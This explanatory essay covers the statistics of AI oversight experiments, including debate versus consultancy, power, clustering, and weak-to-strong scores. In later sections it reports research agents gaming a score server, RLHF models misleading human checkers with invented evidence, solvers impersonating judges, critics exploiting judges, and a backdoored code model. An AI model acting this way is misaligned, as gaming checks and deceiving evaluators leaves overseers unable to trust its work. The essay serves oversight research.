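Researchers often use AUROC to compare overseers without choosing a threshold. AUROC is the chance that an overseer gives a random faulty item a higher suspicion score than a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, an overseer might give three faulty programs scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three sound programs scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The faulty program has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs of one faulty and one sound program, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

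AUROC doesn't change with the share of faulty items, and an overseer can't raise it by flagging more of everything. But it also includes parts of the ranking that nobody would use. Two overseers with the same AUROC can have very different catch rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which may be the only rate that matters to the people who follow up the flags.

*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) uses AUROC to test debate on a task close to the real purpose of oversight. AI developers increasingly rely on AI to do safety research, and a model could sabotage that work unnoticed. The paper uses an existing benchmark based on nine AI safety papers, and people do poorly at judging whether the code they see is a study's original or a subtly sabotaged version.

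Debate gave little or no benefit over a single model judging alone. Splitting the search among many agents, each looking in parallel for one narrowly defined kind of sabotage, worked better. Its AUROC was about 0.09 higher than the lone judge's, which means it correctly ranked about 9 more of every 100 pairs of one sabotaged and one clean example.

One possible explanation is that the hard part of this task is finding the fault, whereas debate is designed to help a judge decide between existing claims. But Yudelson and colleagues describe the gain of 0.09 as within noise. That weakens the negative result too, because an experiment that can't distinguish 0.09 from chance could have missed a moderate benefit from debate.

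## How many judgements are needed to trust a difference?

The sabotage-detection test has too little statistical power to distinguish a moderate gain from chance. Power is the chance that a study of a given size detects a difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and count a difference as detected when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the two protocols were equally good.

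Suppose judges reach independent verdicts under two protocols, with true accuracies p₁ and p₂. Each protocol then needs this many verdicts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Together they contribute a factor of about 7.85. Detecting 84% against 74% takes:

n = 7.85 × (0.134 + 0.192) / 0.10² ≈ 256 verdicts per protocol

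Detecting a 5-point difference near 80% accuracy takes about 1,000 judgements per protocol, and halving the difference roughly quadruples that number. A 2-point difference, like the one Arnesen and colleagues found between debate and two consultants read side by side, would take about 7,000. Their test had 433 questions, but they used the same questions for both protocols, which lowers the number needed.

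### A 10-point difference with p = 0.04

Michael and colleagues compared 154 human debates with 96 human consultancies. If the true accuracies were 84% and 74%, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.134/154 + 0.192/96) ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 points

A true difference of 10 points would then be 1.86 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance. The power would be about 46%, so more than half of such studies would miss the difference.

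A significant result from a low-powered study tends to overstate the true difference, even though the p-value is valid. In a study of this size, a difference has to be at least about 10 points to reach significance. If debate's true advantage were 5 points, any significant result in its favour would be at least about twice the true figure.

Low power also raises the share of positive findings that are false. Suppose researchers test 100 protocols, of which 10 are really 10 points better than the baseline and 90 are no better. Studies of this size would detect about 5 of the 10 better protocols, and about 2 of the other 90 would look significantly better by chance. About a third of the positive findings would be false, compared with about a fifth if the studies had 80% power.

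This result could easily have missed statistical significance. The published percentages and p-value fit 130 correct verdicts in the debates and 71 in the consultancies. With one fewer correct verdict in the debates, p would have been 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 21 points.

The 46% is calculated by treating the observed difference as the true one. Power calculated that way only restates the p-value, so it adds no evidence against debate. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, distinguishes using it to argue that a result is true or false, which is a known mistake, from using the same arithmetic to work out how large a study should be. For example, a study with p = 0.049 would need to be about twice as large to have 80% power to detect the difference it observed.

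The significance test also assumes that sessions are independent, which these were not fully. Several questions came from the same story, some questions appeared in more than one debate, and the participants changed over time. Michael and colleagues checked whether verdicts on the same story or question resembled each other more than verdicts in general, and found little sign that they did. But with only about 1.5 sessions per question and two or three per story, the check could have missed a moderate resemblance.

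They also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between judges. It estimated that the odds of a correct verdict in consultancy were about half those in debate (p = 0.0487). Differences in the judges' skill therefore probably don't explain the result, but the model did not allow for differences between the people arguing.

### The two studies that found no benefit

The earlier negative results came from a larger experiment and a smaller one. For the larger one, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or wrong answer to questions from a draft of QuALITY. Each argument was up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds to look at the whole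 story and whatever help their condition provided.

The researchers broke down accuracy by how they had chosen the wrong answer for each question:

| Why they chose the wrong answer | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers often picked it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers found it the most tempting | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
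| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Parrish and colleagues give no confidence interval for this comparison, but the released data allow a rough one. The data cover 1,472 questions, each with three judges per condition, or about 4,400 verdicts per condition. If the three verdicts on a question count as one observation, the interval runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 1. Allowing for the questions that share a story would widen this interval, and comparing conditions question by question would narrow it.

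The study was therefore large enough to detect a 10-point benefit from arguments if there had been one. But the finding of no benefit depends on the baseline, because judges with both quotations and arguments were 1 to 5 points more accurate than judges with only the story.

The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added written replies to the opening arguments. Parrish and colleagues tried out 32 judges and kept the best 16, who had up to five minutes per verdict and could abstain. When they did not abstain, judges who had read the arguments and replies were right 78% of the time, compared with 81% for those who had only the story and quotations. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage abstaining, both figures were 83%. Neither arguments nor replies had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

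This second null result is weaker evidence. The paper reports neither the number of verdicts nor an interval, and one of its tests implies it had only 13 judges. If the effect of arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), the 95% interval with 13 judges would extend about 6 points on either side of the estimate. Under the ordinary payments, the interval would run from about 9 points worse to 3 points better, which would exclude a large benefit but not a small one.

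Low power therefore doesn't explain why later studies were more positive. Michael and colleagues suggest three other reasons. Their judges could continue a debate for as long as they wanted, could question the debaters, and could not see the story. Later work with AI debaters gives little support to the first two. Arnesen and colleagues found two-round debates no more accurate than one-round debates, and Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges ask questions made no difference. Hiding the story is a more plausible reason, because a judge who can't skim it has to rely on the debaters. Another difference is that many of the debaters in Michael and colleagues' study had experience of competitive debating.

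The baselines differed too. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations. Michael and colleagues tested whether adding an opponent helps a judge who would otherwise hear only one consultant, and they never gave judges quotations alone. Both results can be true, because an opponent also supplies the evidence for the other answer.

### When verdicts are not independent

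Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts in their main test with human judges, but from only 21 people, who all worked through the same 47 questions. With four protocols, each had about 240 verdicts, or five per question. If a question is unusually hard, all five judges may get it wrong, so their verdicts carry less information than five verdicts on different questions. Statisticians call this clustering. A common approximation is:

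effective number of verdicts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of verdicts per question and r is the correlation between verdicts on the same question. If r were 0.3, the 240 verdicts would give as much information as about 109 independent ones. Verdicts by the same judge also tend to resemble each other, which lowers the effective number further.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for AI models on two reading tests with several questions per passage. Allowing for the clustering of questions by passage tripled the standard error on one test but raised it by only 10% on the other.

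Comparing protocols on the same questions can more than make up for this, because a hard question lowers accuracy under both protocols and much of its effect cancels out. In an invented experiment, five judges answer each of 40 questions after a debate and five others answer it after a consultancy:

| Number of questions | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
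| 12 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 6 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Judges are right in 168 of 200 verdicts after debate (84%) and 148 of 200 after consultancy (74%). The interval for the 10-point difference depends on the method:

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all 400 verdicts as independent | 4.0 points | 2 to 18 |
| Allow for clustering by question, but not pairing | 6.5 points | −3 to 23 |
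| Take the difference on each question, then average | 3.2 points | 4 to 16 |

The second method uses the average accuracy on each question instead of single verdicts. The third also uses the fact that the same questions are hard under both protocols, as in Miller's formula:

paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two accuracies, adjusted for clustering. The correlation is between the two protocols' per-question accuracies, and is about 0.75 in this example.

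Pairing also reduces the number of questions a study needs. With the variation in this example and five judges per question, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power would take about 130 questions with a paired analysis and about 520 without one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly concludes that pairing can allow a study to detect differences several times smaller.

Khan and colleagues report p = 0.001 for debate against consultancy when judges only read the transcript, and p = 0.048 when they could also ask questions. If the standard error were moderately larger, only the first result would remain statistically significant, although a paired analysis might make the second more convincing. Researchers can account for judges and questions together with a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much accuracy varies between judges, questions and protocols.

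Even the right standard error can be misleading in a small study. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The usual correction for clustering also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. For a single accuracy, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%. For clustered questions, they recommend a Bayesian model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small, so correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

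### Comparing several protocols

A study that makes many comparisons will often find a significant one by chance. If none of the differences is real and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive among k tests is:

1 − 0.95^k

When there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 19% for four independent tests and 37% for nine. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, debate helped one of the four judges when nothing was hidden from them, with a p-value of 0.037. The correction raises that to 0.15, which is no longer significant.

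Deciding which comparisons to count takes some judgement. Michael and colleagues had four conditions, which allow six pairwise comparisons, and multiplying 0.04 by six gives 0.24. Correcting for all six is probably too strict, since the main question was how human debate compared with human consultancy. But if a difference with GPT-4 would also have counted as support for debate, the corrected value for two comparisons is 0.08. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by naming their main comparison before collecting data.

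A further mistake is to compare p-values instead of protocols. Michael and colleagues found a significant difference with human debaters and none with GPT-4, which may suggest that debate needs skilled debaters. But with GPT-4, the 95% interval for debate's advantage runs from about −15 to 11 points, so a 10-point benefit is still possible. To test whether debate's advantage was larger with humans, one has to subtract the two advantages:

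(84 − 74) − (78 − 80) = 12 points

The 95% interval for this figure runs from about −4 to 28. The paper plausibly suggests that more skilled debaters make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, but these data can't establish this.

Separate error bars can also mislead in the opposite direction. The intervals for human debate (about 78% to 90%) and human consultancy (about 65% to 83%) overlap, although the test of the difference was significant. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, therefore recommends reporting intervals for the differences, widened to allow for the number of comparisons.

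To show that a protocol makes no useful difference, researchers need to decide in advance what range of differences would be negligible, and then find that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. A p-value above 0.05 is not enough to show this.

### Many verdicts from few models

Human verdicts take a long time to collect. Khan and colleagues' experiments with human judges took over a thousand hours of the judges' time. Model judges can read thousands of debates in the time a person takes to read a few, so a study that uses them can run every protocol on the same hundreds of questions. This makes the estimated differences between protocols much more precise.

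Running the same model again on the same questions has a limited benefit, because it averages out random variation in the model's answers but not the luck of which questions the researchers chose. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and two models, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the study can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6, and getting below that requires more questions.

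Whether the choice of questions should count as a source of error depends on the claim being made. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Accuracy on the population has a wider interval, and two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population, according to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work. Oversight researchers nearly always want accuracy on the population, because they need oversight to work on questions outside the test.

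The same reasoning applies to the judges. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls but used only four judge models, three of them from Google. Their results can be precise for those four and still be weak evidence about other models. A researcher could count each model as one observation and record only whether debate helped it. If debate made no difference on average and each model was equally likely to do better or worse with it, all four would change in the same direction 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴). At least six models would have to agree to bring this below 5%, and more if related models tend to make the same mistakes.

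Studies with human judges usually sample more individuals, but they may be unusual too. Khan and colleagues selected 21 judges from 30, and Parrish and colleagues kept the better-performing half of their judges for the two-turn study. Selection can make verdicts less noisy, but the results then apply only to judges selected in this way.

Model judges could still make human studies cheaper. Arawjo describes prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human scores to estimate and correct the bias in a much larger set of model scores. Running significance tests directly on the model scores can produce false findings, even when the model agrees closely with people. In debate experiments, researchers could collect human verdicts on a random sample of transcripts and model verdicts on all of them. The more closely the model's verdicts predicted the human ones, the more the transcripts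 judged only by the model would narrow the confidence interval for human accuracy. If the model predicted human verdicts poorly, researchers would have to pay for more of them.

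## Does a score keep its meaning once methods are optimised for it?

More verdicts make a score more precise, but they don't protect it from people or models trying to raise it. Researchers disagree about whether a standard score is worth that risk. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks argues that safety research suffers from not having one. People who design learning algorithms agree on which number should go up, so they know what to work on and can tell whether it worked. Without such a number, newcomers are unsure what to do, and a few prominent researchers steer the field. For auditing, the search for hidden problems in a model, Marks proposes scoring research tools by how much they help AI agents find the problems in a standard set of test models.

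Richard Ngo replied in the comments that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead people astray, and that junior researchers should try to understand misalignment instead of optimising other people's proxies. Marks agreed with the first point but thought this metric could become a good one. A metric's value therefore depends largely on how well it keeps its meaning when people or models optimise for it, and some experiments have now tested this for oversight.

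### Nine agents and one number

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test in April 2026, using performance gap recovered (PGR) as the score. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small public models. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better. The training examples came from two public preference datasets, and the test set combined new examples from those datasets with examples from two others.

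Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, choosing their own experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. They had no access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR. After five more days and 800 combined hours of work, their best method reached 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

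This is good evidence for Marks's side of the argument. The agents could try an idea, read the PGR and decide what to do next without waiting for anyone's opinion. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of judgement about which ideas are promising. Several of the methods were also sensible approaches to supervision. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely each weak label was to be wrong and combined that estimate with the strong model's own prediction.

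The researchers then tried two of the methods on other tasks, adjusting their settings but not the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics answers. On checking programs it had 0.47, about twice the best result from human-tuned methods. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programs, because it relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker there.

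The last trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, and its gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. The researchers suspect that they didn't draw out the model's full ability, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its opinion. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

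A reader could take 0.97, 0.47 or roughly zero as the result of the same research. The 0.97 figure is the least useful for predicting performance elsewhere, because the agents had received scores on that test set throughout the research. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data researchers use to choose between methods.

The agents also raised the score in ways unrelated to better supervision. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the luckiest of many training runs and used information that the scoring process gave away. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks.

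Researchers usually expose a shortcut by testing the method on data from a different source, where the shortcut should fail. On mathematics and programming, some methods that relied on patterns in the data passed this test, probably because the new data had the same patterns. Competition problems from another source may be harder, for example, but if the most common answer to a problem is usually right in both sets, a method that picks it will do well on both.

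Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work on without overfitting. This partly supports both sides of the dispute, because having a score let the agents make progress very fast, but most of the remaining work is finding out what the score means.

### Approval without correctness

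PGR at least depends on true answers, whereas RLHF optimises human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the consequences in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with RLHF and had people check the models' outputs from before and after the training.

One model answered questions about QuALITY stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers tried two rewards for this model, one learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbots. The other model wrote programs and earned a reward when a program passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests.

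The checkers were 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computing or electronics. The readers had the story and three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program. They checked a sample of 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had produced each output.

| | Change in approval | Checkers' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
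| Stories, reward from similar verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first row, the checkers were right 57% of the time before RLHF but only 41.5% of the time afterwards, which is worse than a coin flip, although they had the story in front of them. A study of the model before RLHF would not have predicted this drop.

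The people checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. The model had learned to write programs that were harder to read but passed the kind of tests people write, and to defend wrong answers about stories with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Training on true correctness instead improved correctness, and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

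The models are very weak by today's standards, and the programming result, with ten checkers, is only just significant (p = 0.049). But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) later found a similar problem with AI judges. Models trained on the verdicts of judges that reason before deciding learned to write adversarial outputs, which exploit weaknesses in a judge. These outputs scored well with a separate, stronger judge and on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark that relies on a model judge.

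### Before training and after it

Most debate experiments use models prompted to argue but not trained on the judge's verdicts. These experiments measure how well the judge assesses the arguments a model produces without that training. Training on the verdicts shifts the model towards whichever arguments the judge rewards.

Optimising against a judge can quickly increase how often it is fooled, even if neither the judge nor the model changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of a model's answers are wrong but more convincing to the judge than any right answer. In a test of the prompted model, these answers fool the judge 5% of the time. If the model instead writes several answers and submits the one the judge rates highest, the chance that at least one is misleading is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, with 10 drafts and about 64% with 20.

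*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, used best-of-N selection as a substitute for training, which takes more compute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and weaker models judged them. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if either side submitted the best of several drafts.

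On programming problems, solutions chosen by the judge's approval won more often but were correct less often. When the judge also read a critique, selection no longer had this effect and accuracy rose. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Selecting the strongest critiques instead of taking any critique made almost no difference, though with only 28 questions across the three kinds of task, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

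Arcadia Alignment regards a good result under selection as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. Reinforcement learning can teach a model a trick that works on all questions, because behaviour the judge favours on one question will be rewarded again on the next. Selection can't do this because it happens separately on each question.

### Debaters trained to win

The first attempt to train debaters for oversight, in 2023, produced no significant increase in judges' accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues got a positive result a year later. Their 8-billion-parameter model first learned from transcripts of earlier debates about QuALITY stories. It then debated copies of itself, writing two versions of each speech, and learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the side it was arguing. The judge stayed fixed during this training, and the debaters never received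 the true answers.

Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points. Arnesen and colleagues report p < 10⁻⁶ for the accuracy gain. On 433 questions, 4 points is only about 17 verdicts, too few for such a small p-value if each question counts once. They probably counted several debates per question, which would make the gain less certain than the p-value suggests.

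They trained a single adviser in the same way, and it also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The two models had learned quite different things. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The adviser seems to have quoted less, although that trend was barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated quotations from its first.

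Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. It ranked the debaters almost as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but its ranking of the advisers was much less similar (0.51). This suggests that the advisers had learned what persuades one particular judge, while the debaters had learned something that works more widely. Being more widely persuasive is not the same as being more truthful, but in this study it went with higher accuracy.

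In a larger test in 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In debate, it also read a critique by another copy of the model. That copy received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. In debate, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there.

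| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap left by the baseline. Burns and colleagues would have measured the gap from the weak supervisor's own performance instead. The weak supervisor here is the judge, which solves 66.7% of the problems by itself. Measured from that score, the baseline recovers 56% of the gap and debate recovers 76%.

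The peaks also understate debate's practical advantage. Finding the peak requires true answers, as with early stopping in weak-to-strong training. A developer without them would probably train past the peak, and the baseline would then lose a good deal of accuracy while debate would lose very little. However, the reported 99.87% probability that debate is better overstates the certainty of the 2-point difference between the peaks, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this.

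They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four combinations of right or wrong solutions and accepting or rejecting verdicts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right ones that it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has 0. Here is an invented judge of 100 solutions, 70 of them right, at two points in training:

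| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Average reward | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Late | 68 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.93 | 73% | 0.25 |

The reward has risen by a third, but the solutions are no better. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls by half, while accuracy falls by only 7 points. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, MCC declined steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

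The transcripts show that the baseline model did this by impersonating the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody had changed the judge.

In early debate trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, training on debate will produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players.

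### Tests on prompted models can mislead

Some of the 2026 results contradict what researchers would have concluded from prompted models. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals from their debates made no measurable difference to the judge, though they left open whether rebuttals help in training. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal did help in training when they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its replies to under 50 words. It made no difference with the ordinary judge. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the comparison is imperfect, but a developer who dropped rebuttals because of the first result might lose a benefit in training.

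Findings about the critic also conflict. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic was enough. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a fixed critic was no better than none, and they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver. A plausible explanation is that the solver has much more chance to learn how to get past a fixed critic during a long training run than when the method only selects among a few drafts.

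Training can also remove the effect of a prompt that an experiment depends on. Kenton and colleagues told one critic to confirm correct solutions and another to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both attacked and nitpicked in the same way, because both had the same reward. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems. Experiments that create dishonesty with a prompt may therefore be weak evidence of how honest a model would be after training on the judge's verdicts.

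Even a judge's accuracy during training can predict the resulting model's quality poorly. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems in which the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, yet the solver's accuracy rose. This can happen if the judge rejects many correct solutions but still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

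Guan and Hou (2026) report the least encouraging result in *When Debate Fails*. They trained models on a version of debate in which one side breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. This is meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error where nobody can find it, but the models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited weaknesses in the estimates. Guan and Hou argue that a lack of scale isn't the only cause, but they trained only 1-billion-parameter models, so the experiment can't show that larger ones would fail. Some debates in their untrained comparison runs also got a misleading perfect Brier score of zero, because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability.

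### How well the remedies work

Testing on entirely new tasks has been the most informative safeguard. It revealed a difference between the two methods found by Wen and colleagues' agents, and the production trial showed how much further the benefit could shrink. Testing on new questions of the same kind protects much less, particularly when the reward comes from a judge. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much smaller with a judge than with true answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. So a trick that fools the judge will also pass a test on new questions marked by the same judge.

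Testing with a different judge helps show whether a model has learned to exploit the original one, and it revealed this in the advisers in Arnesen and colleagues' study. But the adversarial outputs in the 2026 study of reasoning judges fooled the second judge too. Failing with a new judge is good evidence of exploitation, but a model may pass only because both judges have the same weakness.

Limiting how often agents can check their score has worked poorly. Wen and colleagues found that it suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very severe, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks. Tighter limits also reduce the effect of luck only slowly. If 100 equally good methods each receive a PGR with a standard error of 0.05, the highest PGR will on average be about 0.13 too high.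 With 10 methods, it will still be about 0.08 too high.

Using several measures at once makes it harder to raise one at the expense of the others. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, looking at reward, MCC and accuracy together made the problem obvious, whereas a developer looking only at the reward would have seen steady progress. But MCC and accuracy can be calculated only when the true answers are known. A developer could keep a small set of checkable questions, although choosing between training runs by their results on that set would gradually turn it into another target.

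The test cases also need to resemble the real problem. Marks worries about methods that work only on models that researchers have built a fault into, and Wen and colleagues' 2024 study contains an example. A detector that reads a model's internal activations had an AUROC of 99.3% on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs when given a secret cue. A similar detector did little better than chance on the model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF.

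Anthropic also recommends that people inspect the agents' methods as well as their results. This works only if people can follow what the agents did. Wen and colleagues warned in 2024 that a model which has learned to mislead human evaluators may also mislead developers who spot-check it, since they are human evaluators too.
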